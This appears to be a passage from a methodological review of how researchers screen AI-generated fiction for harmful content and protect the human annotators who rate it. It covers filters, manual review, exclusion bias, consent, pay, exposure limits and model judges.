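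Their finding that GPT-4o flagged none of the human-written stories is also hard to believe. Some came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit collection that DeLucia and colleagues thought nobody had examined for hate speech. The project had about 46,000 training pairs based on human-written stories. If GPT-4o had read 10,000 different harmless stories and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000, it would still have flagged about ten. Flagging none suggests that it applied a very lenient standard, especially since violence is so common in ordinary fiction.

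Researchers can test for this problem by adding to the batch a few stories they know to be violent. If the check passes those too, its clean result is little evidence that the other stories are harmless.

Dugan and colleagues describe filtering the machine-written part of each passage but not the human-written opening, which in some rounds came from WritingPrompts. Players in their study read both parts.

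### Trusting the company's safeguards, or using no filter

Park, Kim and Jung knew their method could produce disturbing stories. It gives each main character a dark secret, and one step adds hints of the character's trauma. They pointed out that many great books contain sex and violence, and that a system designed to add vivid detail might produce both.

Park, Kim and Jung relied on ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3, which they said "strictly censor violent or sexual content". That claim is too strong, because in Mahomed and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's own moderation service flagged many television scripts that the company's models wrote. The eight people who compared full stories in Park, Kim and Jung's study could therefore have encountered violent or sexual scenes. Park, Kim and Jung did warn that other models might have weaker limits.

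Bae and Kim said they did not try to filter harmful text, and suggested that a future version of their system could include a toxicity filter. The system rewards unusual themes and endings. Three annotators judged each of 300 pairs of story plans, then each of 300 pairs of stories.

For *LLM Review*, nine students rated stories of about 300 words written by a small Llama model. In their ethics statement, the researchers discuss consent and possible bias but don't mention checking the content. Before the students saw the stories, a colleague could have read one for each of the 100 prompts, about 30,000 words in total, in two hours at 250 words a minute.

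Masoudian and colleagues had the best reason not to filter, because they were measuring bias and removing stereotyped or toxic stories would have changed the result. But their human raters saw only 280 of the roughly 148,000 stories, and judged writing quality and whether a requested trait appeared. The team could have checked those 280 for harmful content before the raters read them, and still measured bias on the full collection.

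Some prompts asked for aggressive or manipulative characters, and a filter would probably have removed the stories that portrayed those traits most clearly. That would have made the models look worse at following the prompts than they were.

A few studies avoid the problem by having no human raters. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) had ten models describe alien creatures and used three model judges to score all 1,800 descriptions. The 100 human participants wrote descriptions but did not rate any. The judges agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.913, but the task was easy because it consisted of ten narrow questions about each creature, such as whether it moved on legs. Agreement among models also doesn't show that people would agree with them, and whether a story is emotionally moving is much harder to reduce to a checklist.

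### Sixty stories, read in full

Li, Zhang and Wan describe the most thorough check among these studies. Before annotators ranked the stories, the team manually reviewed all 60 and found none that were overtly harmful. Three systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V3, had each written one story on each of 20 themes, picked at random from a set of 40. The eight expert annotators, six graduate students of literature and two high-school teachers of Chinese, ranked the stories on qualities such as plot and emotional effect.

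This was a lot of reading. The three systems' stories averaged 5,904, 4,239 and 8,060 tokens, so the total was about:

(5,904 + 4,239 + 8,060) × 20 ≈ 364,000 tokens

The total is approximate because the averages may include stories on the other 20 themes. At an assumed speed of 250 tokens a minute, one person would need about 24 hours to read everything.

Li, Zhang and Wan also generated stories with GPT-5-mini, which would have been far harder to check the same way. Those written with their method averaged 58,657 tokens. Sixty GPT-5-mini stories by the same three systems would have totaled about 1.5 million tokens, or more than 100 hours of reading. A team with stories that long would probably have to use a filter or read only a sample.

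Li, Zhang and Wan do not say in their ethics statement who reviewed the stories. This matters because researchers might judge their own system's stories more leniently if they know which system wrote them. A tired reader could also miss a paragraph after 20 hours. Having two people review the stories separately would make such mistakes less likely, and their disagreements would show how clear the criteria were.

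The researchers don't define "overtly harmful" there either. A story full of slurs would surely count, but one that subtly portrays every foreigner as a thief might not. Other stories could upset a particular reader without being harmful in the usual sense. In one outline in the paper, an elderly woman with Alzheimer's disease keeps phoning her husband, who died in a war years earlier. It turns out that she typed his death certificate herself. Few reviewers would remove this story, but it could be painful for an annotator whose mother has dementia.

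A team could avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding beforehand what it will remove and what it will only warn annotators about.

### The reviewer reads it instead

A manual review reduces the number of people who read a harmful story, but the reviewer still has to read it. Suppose 3 of the 60 stories had been harmful and all eight annotators would have read them. One careful reviewer would have reduced the number of readings of harmful stories from 24 to 3, but would have done all 3 alone.

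The benefit of a full review depends on how many annotators would otherwise read each story. If only one would, the review doesn't reduce the number of people who read a harmful story, because the reviewer reads it instead. Li, Zhang and Wan's review found nothing to remove, so it didn't spare the annotators any reading and added at least one more reader, though the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand.

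Reviewing may still be easier than annotating. A reviewer expects harmful text and can stop at the first passage that rules a story out, while an annotator has to finish the story and think about it carefully enough to rank it. But a reviewer who works through thousands of stories starts to resemble a content moderator and needs the same kind of protection as the annotators.

### What a clean check proves

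A model can write harmful stories and still pass a check of 60. Suppose each story has a chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 are harmless is:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If p is 1%, this is about 55%, so a model that writes one harmful story in 100 would pass more often than not.

Statisticians usually describe what a clean result can rule out by finding the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time. This is called a 95% upper bound:

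(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Finding no harmful stories in 60 therefore doesn't rule out a true rate of about 5%. The same calculation for the 10 stories that Xia and colleagues read gives about 26%.

| Stories checked, all harmless | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Li, Zhang and Wan's annotators ranked only the 60 stories in the review, so if the reviewer made no mistakes, the annotators read no overtly harmful ones. The 5% bound applies to unchecked stories, so it matters to someone who generates a new batch with the same systems and assumes that it will be clean too.

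Xia and colleagues, by contrast, manually checked a sample of 10 stories from a much larger collection. On that evidence alone, up to about a quarter of the unread stories could have been sensitive. GPT-4o's check makes such a high rate less likely, but only to the extent that GPT-4o could recognize sensitive stories and was strict enough to flag them.

Even for a new batch, the 5% bound is somewhat optimistic. It pools the three systems, but each wrote only 20 of the stories, and finding no harmful stories in 20 is compatible with a rate of about 14%. It also assumes that the reviewer notices every harmful story; if the reviewer would notice only 80% of them, the bound for all 60 rises to about 6%.

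The result also depends on the prompts. Li, Zhang and Wan used mild themes, such as "dream" and "a letter from 2035", many of them from essay and fiction competitions. Their result would be a poor guide for a team that uses prompts from WildChat, where explicit requests are common.

### What a filter leaves behind

Many teams with 1,000 stories would use a filter. Suppose 5% of the stories are harmful, and the filter catches 80% of those but also removes 10% of the harmless ones.

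| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Left for annotators | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The share of harmful stories falls from 5% to about 1.2%. An annotator who reads 50 randomly chosen stories now has about a 45% chance of reading at least one harmful story, down from 93%. If three annotators read every remaining story, they will read harmful stories a total of 30 times instead of 150.

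This is a large improvement, but it doesn't justify telling annotators that the stories are safe. Ten harmful stories remain, and they may be unlike the 40 that the filter caught. Classifiers often miss politely worded abuse and short harmful scenes in long stories, so annotators may get little warning before they reach the worst part.

About 70% of the 135 removed stories were harmless. A reviewer could read all 135 and restore the 95 harmless ones, which would leave 960 stories for the annotators. But nearly one in three of the stories the reviewer read would be harmful, about six times the rate in the original 1,000. Reading all 1,000 would take far longer and expose the reviewer to ten more harmful stories, though with many harmless ones in between.

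### How removal can change the results

Removing stories protects annotators, but it can also change which system appears to write better. Suppose two systems each write 100 stories, and annotators rate them from 1 to 5. System A writes 90 good stories, which would average 4.0, and 10 that collapse into pointless abuse, which would average 1.0. Its overall average would be:

(90 × 4.0 + 10 × 1.0) / 100 = 3.7

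System B's 100 stories average 3.8, so B is slightly better. If a filter removes A's 10 abusive stories before annotators see them, A's average rises to 4.0 and A scores higher than B, even though the annotators rated every story they saw fairly.

Removing equal numbers from each system doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A is unusually good at horror. Its 50 horror stories would average 4.5 and its 50 other stories 3.5, for an overall average of 4.0. System B would average 3.8 in both genres. If the filter removes 40 horror stories from each, A's average becomes:

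(10 × 4.5 + 50 × 3.5) / 60 ≈ 3.7

B's average is still 3.8, so B now scores higher, even though both systems' stories went through the same filter. The study mostly compares how well the systems write stories other than horror, rather than fiction in general.

Length can have a similar effect. The stories from Li, Zhang and Wan's method were 8,060 tokens long, nearly twice the 4,239 tokens of those from a rival method. Suppose a filter checks text in 500-token chunks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks. It would remove about 15% of the longer stories and 8% of the shorter ones, even if all were harmless.

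Removing a harmful story also causes problems in studies that compare sets of stories. Li, Zhang and Wan's annotators ranked three stories on each theme, so removing one would have left an incomplete set. The team could have dropped the whole theme, but that would have discarded 5% of the comparison. They could also have generated a replacement, but that would have given the system that wrote the harmful story a second attempt that the others didn't get.

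Dugan and colleagues encountered many offensive or unsafe passages, so they discarded any generated text that OpenAI's filter rated unsafe with more than 35.5% confidence. They acknowledged that this filtering might raise concerns in a study that compares models, but thought it was necessary to keep the experiments useful.

The filter could have affected one of their main findings. Players were better at spotting the machine's sentences when the software could choose any word, however unlikely, than when it kept to more probable ones. For stories, the average scores were 2.50 and 1.65 out of 5. Unrestricted word choice may also have produced more offensive passages. If those passages were especially easy to spot as machine-written, removing them made the gap between the two settings look smaller than it was. If the filter removed similar passages at the same rate under both settings, it may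 have had little effect on the gap.

Even if researchers leave every story in, the data may be incomplete, because annotators who can skip stories will probably skip the most upsetting ones. These are the same kind of stories a filter would remove, so the team should count skipped stories too.

### Reporting exclusions

Readers of a study can allow for removed stories only if they know how many there were and which system wrote them. In the first example, suppose the researchers report that they removed 10 of A's 100 stories and none of B's. The missing ratings must lie between 1 and 5, so A's true average must lie between:

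(90 × 4.0 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 3.7

(90 × 4.0 + 10 × 5) / 100 = 4.1

B's average of 3.8 falls inside this range, so A's lead is uncertain. If only one of A's stories were missing, its true average would be between 3.97 and 4.01, and A would still be ahead.

Dugan and colleagues report removing 3,694 guesses from players who kept giving the same answer, which affected 61 of the 241 players. They do not report how many unsafe passages they removed, so readers cannot work out how much the safety filter changed their comparison of models. Du and Chilton give the size of their collection before and after cleaning, but they combine the removals for harm with all the others, so it is impossible to tell how many horror or crime stories the filters removed.

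A useful account would give the number of stories removed for each system and genre, the reason for each removal, and the filter's name, version and threshold. Dugan and colleagues published their threshold, but the same threshold could give different results with OpenAI's newer moderation models. Saving the filter's score for every story would let later researchers see what a stricter or looser threshold would have removed.

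The number of stories removed can also be a finding. If one system writes 10 unusable stories in every 100 and another writes none, people choosing between them would want to know. A team could report the removal rate separately and compare quality only among the remaining stories.

The toxicity filter that Bae and Kim suggested differs because it would be part of the writing system. If every user got the filter, it would be fair to judge the system by its filtered stories. The results become misleading when researchers filter stories only for the annotators and then draw conclusions about the unfiltered system.

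## What else protects annotators, and does it work?

Any check before annotation will miss some harmful stories, so annotators also need protection while they read and afterwards. Kirk and colleagues compare handling harmful text to handling poisons in a chemistry lab, where people follow set procedures. They recommend briefing annotators about the risks, checking in with them regularly, limiting how much they read, offering support, and debriefing them at the end. Ethics review and consent normally come before these steps.

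Research teams usually adopt several of these measures at once and have no comparison group, so their results seldom show which one helped.

### Ethics review and its gaps

Many institutions have a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. American universities call theirs an institutional review board. Companies can have one too, and DeepMind's reviewed the study plan for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) before the team asked people to judge how toxic a model's writing was.

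Review boards do not count all research on harmful text as human subjects research. In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) studied 190,599 texts from an existing collection of model-generated attacks on various groups, focusing on attacks on people with mental illness. Their review boards did not count this study because a machine had written the texts and the study involved no interaction with people.

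People still had to handle the material. The first author sorted the 2,500 most common names of targeted groups by hand, and the team inspected the labels that language models had produced. Magu and colleagues adopted trauma-informed practices, which are meant to keep researchers emotionally safe, even though the boards had not classed the work as research on people.

The boards asked whether the study was about people, not whether reading the texts could upset someone. A brutal story might therefore go through ethics review if a team recruits strangers to rate it, but not if research assistants label it as part of their job.

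American rules also exempt many low-risk studies, including many surveys, from full review. A study that asks adults to rate plots can look low-risk on the application form if the team hasn't thought about what the stories contain. Teams are most likely to miss this when they aren't looking for harmful content.

A committee's approval also covers only the plan, so annotators may still find the work upsetting, as many of Welbl and colleagues' annotators did.

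### Consent

Annotators should know what the work involves before they agree to take part. Ganguli and colleagues explained the task, why they were collecting the data and what kinds of harmful text people might see. They also told the people trying to provoke the model to stay within their own "risk tolerance", and didn't require anyone to raise a particular subject.

Someone who rates finished stories doesn't have that freedom, because the stories already exist. A team could instead ask annotators at the start which subjects they would rather avoid, without asking why, and assign stories accordingly. This only works if a person or program has already sorted the stories by subject.

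Consent also depends on what the team knows about the stories. People don't have a real choice if the form describes "short stories on everyday themes" but one story in 20 contains a beating. Kirk and colleagues advise teams to include someone with experience of harmful text, or to study earlier research carefully, and to assess the risks before work begins. The team can also read a random sample of the stories and put the results on the form, for example "about one story in 20 contains violence".

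These measures let people decline to read upsetting stories before seeing any, but they don't make the stories less upsetting.

### Warnings

A warning is supposed to help people prepare for upsetting material or avoid it. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that trigger warnings might reinforce harm, citing a 2021 study by Bridgland and Takarangi on warnings and negative memories, but they still think the benefits of warning people probably outweigh the risks.

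A 2023 meta-analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the available experiments on content warnings. Warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material and had no overall effect on how upset they were afterwards. Warnings also didn't reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to look at it.

So a warning is a poor way to reduce annotators' distress. It can still be worth giving, because they are entitled to know what they will be reading, but it protects them only if they can easily act on it.

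Content warnings can also spoil a story. If the twist in a mystery is that the kindly ferryman drowned his passengers, a specific warning about drowning gives away the ending and makes the annotator's suspense score much less meaningful. A vague warning on every story avoids this, but it doesn't help anyone decide which stories to skip. It is better to ask annotators at the start which subjects they want to avoid, since they then never see those stories or the warnings about them.

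### Skipping a story without losing pay

As in DeepMind's Sparrow study, annotators may have to read harmful text before they know that they want to skip it.

Ganguli and colleagues reduced the problem by letting reviewers preview part of the harmful text in a recorded conversation, then either skip the conversation or open the rest. This suits attempts to provoke a chatbot, which are short and often reveal their subject early. But a preview of a story might show only a family picnic when the story ends in a murder.

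A one-sentence content note would work better for fiction, but someone has to read the whole story to write it. A language model could read the story and write the note. A mistake would matter less than in a filter that removes stories, because the annotator could still stop reading.

The right to skip also gives annotators little protection if they lose pay by using it. If a team pays $1.50 per story, an annotator who stops in distress 350 words into a 400-word story earns nothing. Paying by the hour removes this penalty.

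Ganguli and colleagues heard the same advice from people who had worked on user safety at technology companies. They paid their reviewers at least $20 an hour, but because of how the recruitment website worked, they paid most of the people who attacked the model $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Some of those workers reused one template to produce many nearly identical attacks, which the researchers attributed to the incentive to finish more tasks in less time. An annotator paid by the story has a similar reason to rush, or to continue when it would be better to stop.

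Welbl and colleagues paid annotators for the time they worked and let them choose how long to spend on toxic text, switch to other work or drop the task. Some dropped it, which suggests that they really were free to stop.

### Limits on exposure

Teams have limited annotators' exposure by capping the share of harmful texts, the number of items or the hours worked. The table shows one example of each limit and what it permits in practice.

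| Limit | Source | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30% toxic texts | Welbl and colleagues | Up to about 30 toxic texts in every 100 |
| 50 memes a day | Swain and colleagues | About 39 toxic memes a day in the first round |
| Three hours a day | Bonaldi and colleagues | About 1,000 short comments a day |

Welbl and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They had added high-scoring texts to compare models, so the limit partly restrained an increase they had caused. Perspective's mistakes also affected the limit. After strong measures to reduce models' toxicity, annotators judged most of the remaining high-scoring texts harmless.

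The daily limit of 50 comes from Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *STEMTOX*, who had 12 annotators label 6,300 internet memes. Three people labelled each meme, so each annotator's share was:

6,300 × 3 / 12 = 1,575 memes

At 50 memes a day, that takes 32 days. About 77% of the memes were toxic. In a second round, the annotators sorted the toxic ones into hateful, dangerous and offensive, which took each annotator roughly another 25 days.

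The limit spread this material out but did not reduce the total. Annotators labelled every toxic meme three times in each of two rounds, so asking both questions in a single round would have halved the exposure. Swain and colleagues used two rounds to reduce labelling errors.

Spreading the work out may not help. Spence and DeMarco surveyed content moderators and found that those who saw distressing material daily were clearly worse off than those who saw it weekly or monthly. If daily exposure causes that difference, a little every day for two months could be worse than a longer session once a week. The survey can't establish this, but it is a reason to test different schedules before assuming that a daily limit is safest.

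*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) recommends the three-hour limit for people who work with hate speech, along with regular breaks, meetings and an explanation of the work's social purpose. The paper takes these precautions from earlier work by Vidgen and colleagues and describes them as "enough" to safeguard annotators' mental health, but it gives no measurements to support that. The time limit alone seems unlikely to be enough. In the Korean experiment described earlier, people's mood fell sharply after they had read 100 comments in about 18 minutes, and at that pace someone could read 1,000 in three hours.

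Limits designed for memes or comments also don't work well for fiction. Fifty memes might take a few minutes, while 50 stories of 400 words take about two hours. Limiting the number of harmful stories each annotator reads makes more sense. If annotators each read 50 random stories from the invented batch of 1,000, which contains 50 harmful ones, about one in 30 will get at least six harmful stories, more than twice the average. A team that has already scored the stories with a filter can prevent most of this imbalance by dividing the high-scoring ones evenly among annotators.

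Per-person limits matter most when people choose how much work to do. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 50 of the 324 workers made around 80% of the 38,961 attacks on the model, an average of roughly 620 each.

Teams can also reduce how much harmful content annotators read by collecting fewer labels. Kirk and colleagues suggest active learning, in which a program picks the examples that would improve a classifier most and people label only those. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions on German TikTok comments about immigration. None was reliably better than choosing comments at random, though the researchers had already filtered the comments by subject, which may have reduced the benefit of active learning.

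### Why blurring works badly on stories

Moderators who review images can work with a blurred or grey version. Das, Dang and Lease reported in 2020 that interactive blurring, which lets moderators reveal parts of an image as needed, reduced their exposure to harmful content. In 2019 Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan tested simpler changes with people doing real review work. Grey images eased the emotional effect, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

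Annotators can often still tell from a blurred photograph that two people are fighting, but blurred text is either readable or not. Kirk and colleagues suggest masking harmful words, but warn that this may interfere with annotation.

Software that masks words in a story may hide the ones the annotator needs. If it masks "drowned" in the ferryman mystery, the annotator can't follow the plot. Masking only the slurs in a racist character's speech leaves the plot clear, but the annotator still can't judge the dialogue properly. Masking words also doesn't help if the distress comes from what happens to a character over several pages of polite language.

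Rewording has similar limits, and it did little to protect readers' mood in the Korean experiment. Softening a story would also change what annotators are supposed to rate.

Hiding a whole scene behind a neutral summary could work for simple questions, such as whether a story has an ending, but it would not work for questions about style or emotional effect.

### Breaks, check-ins and support

Ganguli and colleagues encouraged people to take a walk, have tea with a friend, practise mindfulness, set a time limit and alternate with less harmful tasks. They based this advice on published research and informal interviews. In the AURA survey, people who worked longer without a break tended to sleep worse, which gives some support for breaks. But people with the heaviest workloads may have had the fewest breaks and the most stress.

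Swain and colleagues added a 15-minute wellbeing session to each day's meeting, with activities suggested by the World Health Organization. Because the session is shared, nobody has to admit to needing it, but it is also another daily obligation. Showing whether it helps would require a comparison with a group that had no sessions.

Check-ins let a team find problems while there is still time to fix them. Kirk and colleagues recommend anonymous and individual ways to give feedback, and time to talk about the work, even if only to complain. They note that regular contact is harder with workers recruited through an outside company.

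Building wellbeing questions into the annotation task helps. Ganguli and colleagues sent their survey by hand through a group chat, and the replies came in irregularly. Welbl and colleagues put theirs in the annotation work. New annotators answered it after their first 100 texts and then about every two and three-quarter hours. One question was whether they knew what support was available, which also served as a reminder.

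Welbl and colleagues asked annotators how the task affected their wellbeing, compared with similar work without toxic language. They used each person's most negative answer, and the results were not reassuring.

| Most negative answer | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| Much more negatively affected | 30.2% |
| A bit more | 32.1% |
| About the same | 26.4% |
| Less | 11.3% |

The first two rows add up to the 62.3% mentioned earlier. This is the share of people who gave at least one negative report, so it could be much higher than the share who felt worse on a typical day. Suppose each annotator answers five times, with an independent 20% chance of a negative answer each time. The share with at least one negative answer would be:

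1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Even so, nearly a third chose the strongest answer at least once. The study had ethics review, hourly pay, a limit on toxic texts, freedom to leave and access to support. These measures may have prevented worse effects, but they didn't prevent all distress.

Support is the hardest measure for a small team to provide. Kirk and colleagues admit that in-house counselling may be too expensive for an ordinary lab, and suggest campus services or free public resources instead. Campus services are useful to student annotators but not to paid workers in other countries.

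Ganguli and colleagues dealt with this by giving the review work to a small group whom they knew better. The reviewers could talk to the researchers and one another every day in a shared chat. The drawback is that each member of a small group has to read more. Three people reviewed each of 1,000 conversations, so if 15 people shared the work equally, each would have read about 200.

### Debriefing and HarmCheck

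Kirk and colleagues want coordinators to end a project by explaining what the research may achieve, and everyone involved to discuss what went wrong or surprised them. Annotators should be able to speak as openly and freely as senior researchers. The paper presents this debrief mainly as a way to improve later projects, and it comes too late to prevent distress. For story raters who work online, a final page could at least list a contact and let them comment anonymously.

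HarmCheck, Kirk and colleagues' checklist, asks for short written statements under five headings:

| Heading | What researchers describe |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm protocol | Who could be harmed, and how the team protected them |
| Preview | Where readers get a warning |
| Distance | How the layout separates harmful examples from the researchers' own words |
| Disclaim | How the paper corrects false claims or gives their origin |
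| Respect | How the paper protects the dignity and privacy of the people portrayed |

Only the first heading in HarmCheck covers annotators directly. The others mostly concern the published paper, so a team could fill in most of HarmCheck well and still have treated its annotators badly.

The first heading can prompt useful details, though. As an example, Kirk and colleagues filled in the checklist for an earlier audit of an image dataset that contained pornography and racist material. The auditors checked in regularly and took turns with the worst parts. They also worked in isolation so that relatives and colleagues wouldn't glimpse their screens, a risk that a team could easily overlook.

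Although HarmCheck is mainly for research that deliberately seeks out harmful content, a team that studies plots could answer the questions under the first heading before recruiting anyone. If the team has nothing to write, it still has time to fix the gap. Kirk and colleagues warn against treating the checklist as a compliance form. They also acknowledge that, as researchers at well-funded Western institutions, they can't claim to have centred their advice on the views of underpaid annotators.

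### Could model judges replace the readers?

The surest way to protect annotators is to have models do their work instead. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict which stories people prefer. The researchers collected 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from the Reddit forum behind WritingPrompts. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, but one had clearly more upvotes. The researchers balanced the pairs so that a judge couldn't succeed just by choosing the longer story.

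Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made judge, chose the more popular story in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some small open models were right in less than 60%. Models that the researchers trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%.

A judge that is right 73% of the time can still be useful for comparing two story-writing systems, provided that its mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer system A's story in 60% of pairs. The judge would choose A in:

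0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 ≈ 55% of pairs

If the mistakes are random, A's lead shrinks but doesn't disappear, and a large enough sample would reveal it. The danger is systematic mistakes, which no sample size can correct. Tutone and colleagues' judge, for example, gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity.

Fein and colleagues then tested generated stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote many stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained judges picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared the two, they chose the judge's best pick 57% of the time and its worst pick 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test.

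That is a weak result, especially since the judge had picked the two extremes from a large set. But people also disagree about fiction, so even a perfect judge would fall well short of 100%. The judges are also old, but the newer GPT Astra-6 had a similar problem with the bedtime stories, and human disagreement can't explain that result.

Teams could also spare annotators by using existing votes, such as the Reddit votes. This way, they don't need to pay anyone to finish an upsetting story. The Reddit voters had chosen to read the stories and could stop whenever they liked. However, newly generated stories have no votes yet.

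### Labels for hate speech

Models have been better at labelling harmful text. Hakimi and colleagues wanted to train a small classifier to recognize hostility toward immigrants. Six people labelled 5,000 comments for $416 in total, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28.

The researchers trained some classifiers on 3,800 human labels and others on up to 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, then tested them all on 1,200 comments that several people had labelled. The classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels did considerably better, at about a tenth of the annotation cost. They had more than six times as many labels to train on, so this doesn't mean that each GPT-5.2 label was better than a person's.

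GPT-5.2's labels lost their advantage when the task was worded differently. People and models had answered two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When GPT-5.2 received one general question instead, it flagged 30.2% of the comments, up from 21.8%. Some other model setups flagged too many comments about border control or competition for jobs. A similar model judging fiction might mistake a story about a border guard for an attack on migrants.

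Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people remain essential for evaluation. In their study, people made about 8,150 judgments, 3,800 for training and the rest for the test comments. Using a model for the training labels would have cut the human reading by nearly half.

Building a safety model can still require people to read a lot. For *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), 12 annotators made 86,736 judgments of chatbot conversations, many of which were harmful, to train and test such models. Each annotator made more than 7,200 judgments on average.

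### Which tasks still need people?

Models are good candidates for narrow questions whose answers people can check. They can label a story's genre, identify whether it has an ending, list the characters' jobs and flag scenes that might upset someone. On labels like these, a model judge's agreement with people has come within a couple of percentage points of people's agreement with each other. A team should still have people label a sample of its own stories, since accuracy on one collection may not carry over to another.

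People are still needed to judge whether a story is frightening, moving or funny, at least until a model's judgments have matched those of readers on similar stories. Members of a group are also needed to say whether they find a portrayal insulting. A model can predict their answers, but its predictions need checking against their actual answers.

Many studies could combine a model judge with human raters. The judge could narrow 1,000 stories to 100, and people could rate those. This would cut the human reading by 90%, but the final comparison would depend on how the judge selects stories, so people should also rate some of the stories it rejected.

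If the work were divided by content instead, with people rating the gentle stories and a model rating the violent ones, nobody would have compared the model's ratings of violent fiction with those of human readers. A few people would still have to read some violent stories to check whether the model can be trusted. They should know what they are agreeing to, be paid by the hour and be free to stop.
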